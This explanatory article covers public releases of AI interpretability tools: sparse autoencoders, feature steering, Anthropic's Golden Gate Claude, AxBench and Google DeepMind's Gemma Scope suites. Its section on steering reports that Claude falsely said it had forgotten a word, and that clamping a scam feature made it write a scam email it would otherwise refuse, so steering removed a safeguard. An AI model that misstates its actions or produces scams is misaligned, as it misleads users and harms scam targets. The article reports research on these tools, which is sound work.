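# Public releases of AI interpretability tools as research infrastructure, product and publicity

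## What interpretability tools are and why organisations release them

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Since May 2024, several organisations have released interpretability tools to the public. Anthropic let anyone chat for a day with a version of its Claude model in which researchers had strengthened one internal concept. Google DeepMind published hundreds of small networks for inspecting its Gemma models. The startup Goodfire gave programmers online access to the internals of a large model. Neuronpedia, a free website, hosts releases from all three and many others.

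Interpretability tools take a lot of engineering and computing to build, and the organisations that pay for them give mixed reasons for releasing them. Some reasons concern other people's research, while others have more to do with the organisation's reputation or sales. It is harder to establish whether any of these tools changed a model that serves real users.

### Activations and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The numbers that the model computes at each layer are its activations. Every new text produces new activations, while the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is, roughly, one position in a list of activations.

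The obvious way to read activations, one neuron at a time, mostly does not work. The method is to collect the texts that make a neuron fire strongly, see what they have in common, and name the neuron after it. Early researchers hoped that this would work, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of its first set of tools. But one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Under the strict definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a neuron is polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its value affects the model's behaviour on both.

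The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this on tiny networks with artificial data, in one case giving a network five features to store in two numbers. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent most of the time. Sparsity seems a fair assumption about language too. In Google DeepMind's example, a model draws on relativity when asked about Einstein and on eggs when writing about omelettes, but rarely on both at once.

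Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when concepts do not outnumber neurons, and they cite recent work that finds some neurons can be interpreted directly. Still, the hypothesis motivated the design of most of the released tools.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts do not line up with single neurons, they may line up with directions. A direction is a pattern across the whole list of activations, in which the numbers keep fixed proportions to one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of such directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way, including features for DNA sequences, legal language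 and Hebrew text.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper behind Google DeepMind's release, set out the version that the laboratory used. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $M$ feature strengths, where $M$ is much larger than $n$:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

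The function $\sigma$ is the sparsity rule. In this design, called JumpReLU, each feature $i$ has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, and any value at or below the threshold becomes zero:

$$\sigma(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The decoder then adds the surviving features back together. Each column $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction:

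$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over billions of tokens of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$$

The left-hand term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The right-hand term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each feature with a strength above zero.

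Earlier SAEs, such as those in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), penalised the total strength of the features (the $\ell_1$ penalty) instead of their number. This makes training easier. A count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient, and JumpReLU has to use an approximation. But the $\ell_1$ penalty weakens every feature, including those that are plainly present. Another rule, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest values and discards the rest.

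A toy example with two-number activations and three features shows the arithmetic. The features have directions $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, and people have labelled them "relativity", "eggs" and "contracts". The biases are zero, every threshold is 0.5, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, although real SAEs learn the two separately. A sentence about an omelette produces the activation $\mathbf{x} = (-3, 2)$.

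The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction in turn:

- relativity: $1 \times (-3) + 0 \times 2 = -3$
- eggs: $(-0.6) \times (-3) + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.4$
- contracts: $(-0.6) \times (-3) + (-0.8) \times 2 = 0.2$

Only "eggs" clears the threshold, so $\mathbf{f} = (0, 3.4, 0)$. The decoder returns $3.4 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (-2.04, 2.72)$. This misses the true activation by $(-0.96, -0.72)$, a squared error of 1.44. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is $1.44 + 0.5 = 1.94$.

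At this value of $\lambda$, the SAE does better without the faint trace of "contracts". Keeping it would cut the squared error to about 1.02 but add another 0.5 to the penalty, for a higher total loss of 2.02. At $\lambda = 0.1$, keeping it gives the lower loss (1.22, compared with 1.54 without it), so an SAE trained with that value would tend to learn a lower threshold. The number of features an activation "contains" therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher picked, which is one reason Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs for the same place in the model, each with a different degree of sparsity.

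The toy case also shows that three features can share two numbers only if they rarely occur together. Suppose a sentence describes Einstein cooking an omelette, and the model adds "relativity" and "eggs" at strength 5 each. The activation is $(2, 4)$. The encoder identifies the right two features but gives each a strength of 2, and the squared error rises to 7.2.

Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn, and its features have no names after training. To label a feature, researchers, or language models working for them, look at the passages where it fires and guess what they share. Google DeepMind, for example, shows a feature that fires on "hot" in "hot cakes" and "socks" in "knock their socks off", and infers that it is related to idioms. The label is a hypothesis, which people can test by raising or lowering the feature while the model runs (feature steering) and watching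 how the output changes. The usefulness of SAEs for practical tasks is disputed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) finds mixed results across 138 studies.

Two other tools recur in the releases. The first, the transcoder, has the same parts as an SAE but predicts the numbers that leave a block of the model from the numbers that enter it, using only a few features at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced it for language models so that researchers could follow a computation through a layer instead of only describing its result.

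A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, with labelled examples, to detect one chosen property, such as whether a text contains a personal name. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, which may be enough if the probe is only used as an alarm. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the information.

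### Four forms of release

An organisation can release the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a file, a website, a paid service or a publicity stunt, and what outsiders can do with it varies greatly between these forms.

Outside researchers benefit most when an SAE's weights are downloadable. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the SAE, alter it, and keep using it after its maker stops supporting it. They also avoid having to store the activations needed to train one. Lieberum and colleagues report that these take up about 100 tebibytes for a single point in one layer of a mid-sized Gemma model, and few university groups could spare that much disk space. However, an SAE works on the activations of a particular model, so it is of little use unless that model also has open weights, meaning that its trained parameters are free to download. Much of the early work on modern models used proprietary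 ones, so outsiders could read about the features but not build on them.

A browsing website lets people examine a model without writing code or having their own hardware. On Neuronpedia, each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most, and visitors can search more than 50 million of these entries or steer a model from the browser. The site is mainly for looking up existing results rather than running experiments, although it has also offered a programming interface since March 2024.

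With a hosted programming interface, the organisation runs the model and the SAE on its own machines, and developers send requests from their own software. Goodfire launched one, Ember, in December 2024 for two of Meta's Llama models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters and is difficult for most people to run. The host can charge for the service or end it. Goodfire deprecated the interface in February 2026, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. However, Goodfire had announced open-source versions of the SAEs in January 2025, and Neuronpedia still lists the one for the larger Llama.

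A public demonstration lets people see an interpretability technique at work, but offers little else. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* was online for 24 hours with one feature turned up, and visitors could not adjust any settings. Far more people can enjoy a demonstration than can use a file of weights, but once it closes, researchers have only the accompanying paper to work with.

A release often takes more than one form. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation offers weights, code and an interactive tutorial for Gemma Scope 2, the set of tools for the later Gemma 3 models.

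### Four kinds of value

Research enablement is work by people outside the releasing organisation that the release made possible or cheaper. Downloads are poor evidence of it, since many people download files they never use. A paper whose experiments depend on the release is much better evidence, especially if the researchers could not have afforded to build the tool themselves. Google DeepMind says in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that its first suite enabled research on hallucination, on identifying secrets that a model knows, and on training safer models. Because the company has an interest in making this claim, it needs to be checked against what outsiders did with the suite.

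Recruitment here means people coming to work for the organisation because of the release. A well-made tool plausibly attracts people who enjoy using it, but this kind of value is the least documented because applicants and employers seldom publish who applied or why.

Reputation is the standing a release earns with researchers, customers, officials or the public. The organisations' own wording suggests that they seek it. Google DeepMind describes Gemma Scope 2 as, to its knowledge, the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Neuronpedia claims to have launched the world's first interpretability API in March 2024, and nine months later Goodfire introduced Ember as the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Google also presented the original Gemma Scope to developers in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, a product post about responsible AI.

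Revenue is money from customers, who may pay for the tool itself or for a product it helps to sell. Investment does not count as revenue. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, less than four months after releasing Ember, but investors pay for what they expect a company to become, so the round is better evidence of Goodfire's reputation than of its sales.

One release can easily have several of these kinds of value. Google DeepMind hoped the first Gemma Scope would speed up other people's work and make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". A doctoral student who chooses Gemma for that reason needs fewer resources to complete a thesis, and Google gets another user of its models. A release can also achieve something other than its stated aim. Anthropic said that it wanted to let people see the impact its interpretability work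 could have, which is a goal about reputation at least as much as research, but a demonstration with that goal might still lead to useful research elsewhere.

### Evidence that a release reached deployment

Deployment practice is how a developer trains, checks, releases or monitors a model that serves real users. A release may help research a great deal without affecting deployment practice. Evidence linking a release to deployment practice falls into three levels of strength.

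The strongest is direct use, meaning that somebody ran the released tool itself on a deployed system. For example, a company whose customer-service chatbot runs on Gemma 2 might load Google DeepMind's SAEs and watch for certain features in live conversations. Direct use requires a tool that fits the product's model, which excludes the proprietary models behind the best-known chatbots unless their owner releases a tool for them. A tool may still work if the model has been adapted. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the basic version of Gemma 2 9B did almost as well on the version tuned for chat, measured by how little inserting them into the model disturbed its predictions.

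Use in development is weaker but still substantial. Developers use the released tool to build or test the method they deploy, but the deployed system does not contain the tool. For example, engineers might explore a released SAE to learn where a model encodes personal names, then train a low-compute probe at that location to monitor customers' text without running the SAE. Establishing this kind of use requires a record of the work, such as a technical report that names the release and explains how the engineers used it.

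The weakest evidence that a release mattered is that a deployed method looks like the released one or comes from the same people. This evidence is also the easiest to find, but it does not show that the release mattered, because the deployed method may have unrelated sources. Probes became popular through academic work in the second half of the 2010s, so a company that puts a probe on its chatbot in 2026 could have learned the technique from any of many papers. Barez and colleagues trace the mathematics of SAEs to research on sparse coding in the 1990s.

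Shared authorship does not show that releasing a tool contributed to a monitor either. An interpretability team inside an AI company has the skill to build a monitor and private access to the company's models, and would have both even if the company had published nothing, so its research may have led to the release and the monitor separately. Publication may well help indirectly, because outsiders find faults in the tool or good publicity persuades managers to keep funding the team. But showing that it helped produce a particular monitor requires separate evidence, such as an engineer's account of a fault that an outside user found and the team then fixed in the deployed version.

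## Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's one-day public demonstration

In May 2024, visitors to Anthropic's chat website could click on a bridge logo and talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model, that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in most conversations. Anthropic gave examples in its announcement. If someone asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. If they asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say the Golden Gate Bridge.

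Anthropic's researchers had found a feature inside Claude that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they held it at a high strength while people chatted with the model. They had not retrained Claude or instructed it to talk about the bridge. The demonstration accompanied a research paper published earlier the same week.

### The bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on a model that Anthropic was selling. Anthropic's previous study had used a one-layer model. This time the team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and each SAE accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest SAE's features never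 fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

One of the features was for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones included some on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations fit the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the strong activations were rated highly consistent with it. The feature also fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

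Outsiders could check little of this. The web version of the paper lets readers browse sample texts for individual features, but Anthropic released neither Claude's weights nor the SAEs. Templeton and colleagues also withheld the model's size and left the units off some graphs, explaining that the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". The demonstration was online for only 24 hours.

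### How feature steering works

A steered model processes a text as usual up to the layer on which researchers trained the SAE. There, software changes the activation and passes the result to the remaining layers. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) spells out clamping, the form of steering that Anthropic's paper used.

The SAE first reads the activation $\mathbf{x}$, which gives a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$ and an imperfect reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f})$. The software records what the reconstruction missed:

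$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f})$$

It then replaces the strength of one chosen feature, $f_i$, with a fixed value $\alpha$ and leaves the other strengths alone. If $\mathbf{f}'$ is the edited list, the new activation is what the decoder makes of $\mathbf{f}'$, plus the part that the SAE had missed:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}') + \mathbf{e}$$

Without $\mathbf{e}$, steering would also throw away everything that the SAE failed to capture, which in Claude's case could be as much as 35% of the variance. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the unchanged features cancel out, and the whole procedure amounts to moving the activation along one direction:

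$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The toy SAE from the previous section can show what this does. Its "eggs" direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and its "relativity" direction is $(1, 0)$. The omelette sentence, with activation $(-3, 2)$, activated only the "eggs" feature, at strength 3.4. Subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the true activation left an error of $(-0.96, -0.72)$.

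Suppose someone wants the model to bring relativity into its answer and clamps that feature at 4. The decoder now returns $4 \times (1, 0) + 3.4 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (1.96, 2.72)$. Adding back the missing part gives $(1, 2)$, which is the original activation moved 4 units along the "relativity" direction. Encoding this new activation with the SAE gives 1 for "relativity" and 1 for "eggs", so both ideas are available to the later layers.

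Clamping the feature at 10 gives $(7, 2)$. The SAE's value for "relativity" is now 7, but the sum for "eggs" is $-0.6 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 2 = -2.6$, well below the threshold, so the SAE no longer detects the omelette. Real activations contain far more than two numbers, so two features will seldom interfere this badly. But there are millions of features, and they cannot all be at right angles to one another, so strong steering can damage whatever else the model was representing.

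The software repeats the edit at every token, in both the user's message and the reply. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so switching it off immediately restores the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, while prompting adds text to the model's input.

Some researchers use the simpler method of adding a fixed amount of the direction, $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$, whatever the feature's current strength. This has the same effect as clamping when the feature is inactive. If the feature is already active, adding raises it above $\alpha$, the level clamping would set.

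### Whether the feature causes the behaviour

Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that a feature can cause behaviour. The researchers had worked out what the feature meant from texts in which it was active. They then clamped it to ten times its highest recorded strength in conversations where it would normally have been inactive, and Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's announcement does not include the strength used in the public version. If the feature had only accompanied mentions of the bridge, without affecting the later layers, turning it up should not have produced more mentions.

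Templeton and colleagues obtained similar results with features that matter more for safety. Clamping a feature for errors in code made Claude invent an error message for a bug-free program. With a scam-email feature at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a request for $1,000,000 that it would otherwise have refused to write. The researchers also asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had. When they turned up a feature for internal conflict, Claude revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget it.

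These examples are hand-picked. The researchers chose the bridge feature because it was easy to interpret, and they warn that it does not represent the rest. They also compared it only briefly with other ways of steering. For a few concepts, they subtracted Claude's activations on counterexamples from its activations on examples, and steered the model with the difference. This usually failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the SAE feature succeeded. But they had very few examples per concept, and they said the method might do better with more.

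The public demonstration added almost nothing to this evidence. Visitors saw only the model's replies. A hidden instruction to mention the bridge at every opportunity might have produced similar replies, so visitors had to trust Anthropic's account of what was happening inside the model. The demonstration also gave the research a much larger audience, which critics who see interpretability releases as publicity can fairly cite.

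Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change", a stronger claim than saying that the feature has an effect. To be useful for controlling a model, an intervention must also leave the model's other abilities intact, and it should offer something that a written instruction does not. The demonstration tested neither, but Anthropic and others soon tested both.

### Anthropic's test on social biases

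In October 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, a more systematic study of the same model. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, each at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and gave the model multiple-choice tests of bias and general knowledge.

Steering between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on the model's general knowledge. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The researchers were surprised that the usable range was the same for all 29 features. If these numbers are multiples of a feature's maximum strength, as in the May paper, then the tenfold setting that made Claude call itself a bridge was well outside that range. Such a loss of accuracy would be a serious problem in a product, though it hardly matters in a novelty chatbot.

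Within the usable range, adjusting a feature often influenced the model's answers on the intended topic. Raising the strength of a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the score for age bias by 17% and for disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

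However, the labels were a poor guide to side effects. Over the same range, the anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Turning up the feature "Gender bias awareness" raised the score for gender bias by 10% and for age bias by 13%, although its name might suggest that it would make the model fairer. Researchers had labelled the features by the texts that activate them, and a feature that activates on discussions of gender bias doesn't necessarily make the model less biased.

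Anthropic concluded from a study of feature steering that the method might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone planning to deploy a steered model would first need to evaluate it carefully. Limited experiments also suggested that ordinary prompts could shift the model's answers on abortion and immigration about as precisely as steering did. These results make it hard to call steering surgical. The study is small, covering 29 features out of millions and relying on multiple-choice questions, but Anthropic had little reason to make its own method look bad.

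### AxBench and other tests on open models

Goodfire was meanwhile selling feature steering to developers through Ember, a hosted service. Researchers who wanted to test steering independently used open models for which other organisations had released SAEs.

The largest comparison came in January 2025, when Wu, Arora and colleagues tested about a dozen methods in *AxBench*. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, with SAEs from Google DeepMind and feature labels from Neuronpedia. They drew 500 concepts for each of four places in the models. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ten ordinary requests. They used half of the requests to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, then scored that strength on the other half.

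Another language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it did what the user asked, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. An answer from a later experiment shows how this works. Jørgensen and Hansen turned up an "alcohol" feature in Gemma and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model correctly answered "Bonsoir", then advised the user to drink responsibly. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for following the request and 1 for fluency:

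$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{1}} = 1.5$$

In AxBench, the SAE features came out far behind prompting and fine-tuning.

| Method | How it changes the output | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction, written by another model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Learns a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from labelled examples | 0.543 |
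| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds one feature's direction | 0.165 |

The difference in means is essentially the method that had performed badly in Anthropic's paper. When Wu and colleagues gave it 72 examples with each concept and 72 without, it beat the SAE. An SAE may therefore have an advantage when there are only a handful of examples, but its makers have to train it first, while the difference in means needs only a small dataset.

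Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels. Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings, so a feature may steer the model well towards something its label does not describe. To get round this, they used the labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the steering score fell slightly to 0.157, so a feature that detects a concept well is not necessarily good for producing it.

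AxBench averages over hundreds of concepts, while Golden Gate Claude used one carefully chosen feature. A closer open imitation steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a single Eiffel Tower feature and searched for the best strength. Low strengths had no visible effect, and high ones produced strings such as "E E E E". The best setting was about twice the feature's highest recorded strength, compared with ten times in Anthropic's paper. On 400 requests, marked much as in AxBench, the steered model scored 0.44, while a model simply instructed to mention the tower scored 1.67. Clamping worked better than adding, and a penalty on repeated words made the answers more fluent, but steering up to eight Eiffel Tower features at once hardly improved the results further.

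These scores came from a different model and a different judge, so they cannot be compared directly with AxBench's 0.165. They suggest that careful choices help but do not close the gap to prompting. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) also worked with Llama 3.1 8B and came to a similar view in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They reproduced basic steering, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. A larger model such as Claude 3 Sonnet may tolerate strong steering better, but that is hard for outsiders to test without the model's weights or its SAEs.

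### Why the 2026 reply reached a different conclusion

Jørgensen and Hansen wrote their paper as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They used the larger of AxBench's two Gemma models, SAEs from the same Google DeepMind release, and the same scoring system. With their selection of features, steering performed about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several sets of topics, scoring roughly 0.6, but prompting was still better.

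They mainly changed how they chose and labelled the features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that its activity predicted best. They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, along with features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

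AxBench thus measured how well a feature steers if someone picks it from a list and trusts its label, whereas the reply measured how well the most promising features steer, so both results can be right. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave their selected features the original Neuronpedia labels, those features still steered better than random ones, so selection itself accounts for some of the improvement. Simpler topics probably helped too, since prompting scores also rose. Golden Gate Claude is consistent with these explanations, as its feature came from millions of candidates and had an unusually clear meaning.

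The two studies also differed in technique. Wu and colleagues added the feature's direction, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamped the feature. The reply also attributes the gap to AxBench applying one strength to every feature, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept, so this probably explains little. The judge is another source of error. When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a feature labelled "training", Gemma drew a house using the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it zero on whether it included the concept.

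It is unclear how far the improvement extends beyond Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their method on Llama 3.1 8B, using another group's SAEs, but failed to steer it well.

There is still a case for steering. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting starts with an advantage in any test of this kind. Users can also get round an instruction with a jailbreak, a message designed to make the model ignore its restrictions, but no message can stop the software from editing an activation. AxBench does not measure resistance to jailbreaks, and a developer might accept a somewhat clumsier model to get it. But a steered model could have other weaknesses, and Anthropic's scam-email example shows that steering can also remove a safeguard.

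Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend feature steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research, for checking whether a feature's label is right.

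## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its open Gemma models, which let outsiders test feature steering themselves. The first set, Gemma Scope, came out on 31 July 2024, and the much larger Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025. Between the two releases, the DeepMind team found that SAEs did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and made SAE research a lower priority.

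### What the two suites contain

Each layer of a Gemma model has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that carries information from one layer to the next. For the first suite, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP.

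DeepMind trained SAEs on every layer of two Gemma 2 models, using at least two sizes of SAE at each of three sites per layer. The smaller model has 26 layers and the larger has 42, so two sizes per site makes 68 × 3 × 2 = 408 SAEs. The main release also has some extra sizes and a few SAEs for a third model. Counting the versions with different degrees of sparsity, there are over 2,000 SAEs.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
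|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
| Layers with SAEs | All in the 2B and 9B models, three in the 27B | All in every model |
| Chat-tuned versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every layer of every model |
| Features per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Transcoders | 2B model only | Every layer of every model |
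| Tools spanning several layers | None | Crosscoders for every model, cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (23 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 features at every site in every layer. Four layers of each model, spread from a quarter to 85% of the way through, have a wider choice of sizes. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the documentation for one of the models, recommends medium-sized SAEs with 30 to 60 features active per token for most purposes.

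Gemma Scope 2's better coverage of chat models matters for safety research because refusals and jailbreaks happen in conversation. For the first suite, the team trained its few chat SAEs on ordinary documents formatted as user messages. For the second, it took the SAEs for each base model and trained them further on Gemma's replies to real users' prompts.

### Changes to the training

Both suites use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind replaced the fixed penalty per active feature with one that grows with the squared difference between the number of active features and a target, $(\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0 - L^\star)^2$, so researchers can choose a sparsity level directly. A further penalty discourages features that fire very often, which tend to be slightly harder to interpret.

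The team also adopted a Matryoshka loss to reduce a fault called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature. Both should activate on a text about dogs, but the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by building the animal direction into "dog" and leaving "animal" inactive. Anyone who then used the "animal" feature to find texts about animals would miss the ones about dogs.

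A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activation several times, using only the first $m$ features in its list each time, for several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

To see why this helps, let "animal" be the direction $(1, 0)$, and suppose a text about dogs produces the activation $(1, 1)$. An SAE with absorption learns a "dog" feature along $(1, 1)$ and reconstructs the activation perfectly with that feature alone. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, its loss is $\lambda$. An SAE without absorption uses $(0, 1)$ for "dog" and needs both features for the same reconstruction, which gives a loss of $2\lambda$, so ordinary training favors absorption.

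Now suppose that the SAE must also rebuild the activation from its first feature alone, which is "animal". If that feature doesn't fire, the extra error is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, and the total loss is $2 + \lambda$. If it fires at strength 1, the extra error is only 1, and the total is $1 + 2\lambda$. Firing both features now gives the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. The general feature therefore has to fire on dogs too, because one of the reconstructions leaves out the specific feature.

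The transcoders changed as well. Most of those in the new suite, which predict an MLP's output from its input, come in a second version with a skip connection:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ models the linear part of the MLP's computation, leaving the features to describe the rest. In the team's tests, this gave more accurate predictions at the same sparsity. A cross-layer transcoder also lets a feature in one layer contribute to the outputs of later layers, so a concept that persists through the model need not appear as a new feature in each layer. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others as the model produced an output. Crosscoders use a single set of features to describe the residual stream at several layers,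 four in this release.

### What the published evaluations measure

The main test in both papers is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page for one SAE from the middle of the smallest Gemma 2, lists a loss of 2.94 for the intact model and 3.05 with the SAE in place. Wiping out the layer's activations raises the loss to 12.44, so using the SAE's reconstruction instead avoids 99% of that increase. The result looks less impressive in terms of probability, since a rise of 0.11 means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average ($e^{-0.11} \approx 0.90$, taking the geometric mean).

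*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well several SAEs from the first Gemma Scope suite reconstruct activations from the same layer. One SAE, with about 16,000 features and about 82 active at a time, left 21% of the variance unexplained overall and 26% on content tokens.

To test interpretability, Google DeepMind had a language model explain each feature from examples, then use the explanation to predict which other texts would activate the feature. Larger SAEs, and those with more active features, reconstructed the activations better without becoming much harder to interpret. For the first suite, Lieberum and colleagues also cited ratings by people, who found JumpReLU features about as interpretable as those from competing designs. These tests do not show whether an SAE is useful, and according to both papers, researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure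 of an SAE's quality.

### Why few outsiders could have built them

To train SAEs on this scale, researchers run the model over billions of tokens and save the activations. In the smallest Gemma 2, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAE sizes on 8 billion tokens and used 4 bytes for each number. One site in one layer therefore needs

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 2304 \times 4 \approx 7.4 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes},$$

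or about 74 terabytes. The residual stream in all 26 layers comes to 1.9 petabytes, and adding the other two sites roughly triples that. A group with the disks would still have to read them fast enough. At 1 gibibyte per second, about the minimum the team needed to train one SAE on the 9B model without delays, a single pass through 74 terabytes takes 19 hours.

Researchers can avoid storing activations by generating them as needed, which may suit someone training a single SAE whose settings are already known. This is expensive for repeated training runs. The team estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. The first suite took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

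An SAE can have more parameters than the model it is trained on. The residual stream of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 2,560 dimensions, so an SAE with about a million features needs $2 \times 2560 \times 2^{20} \approx 5.4$ billion parameters for its encoder and decoder.

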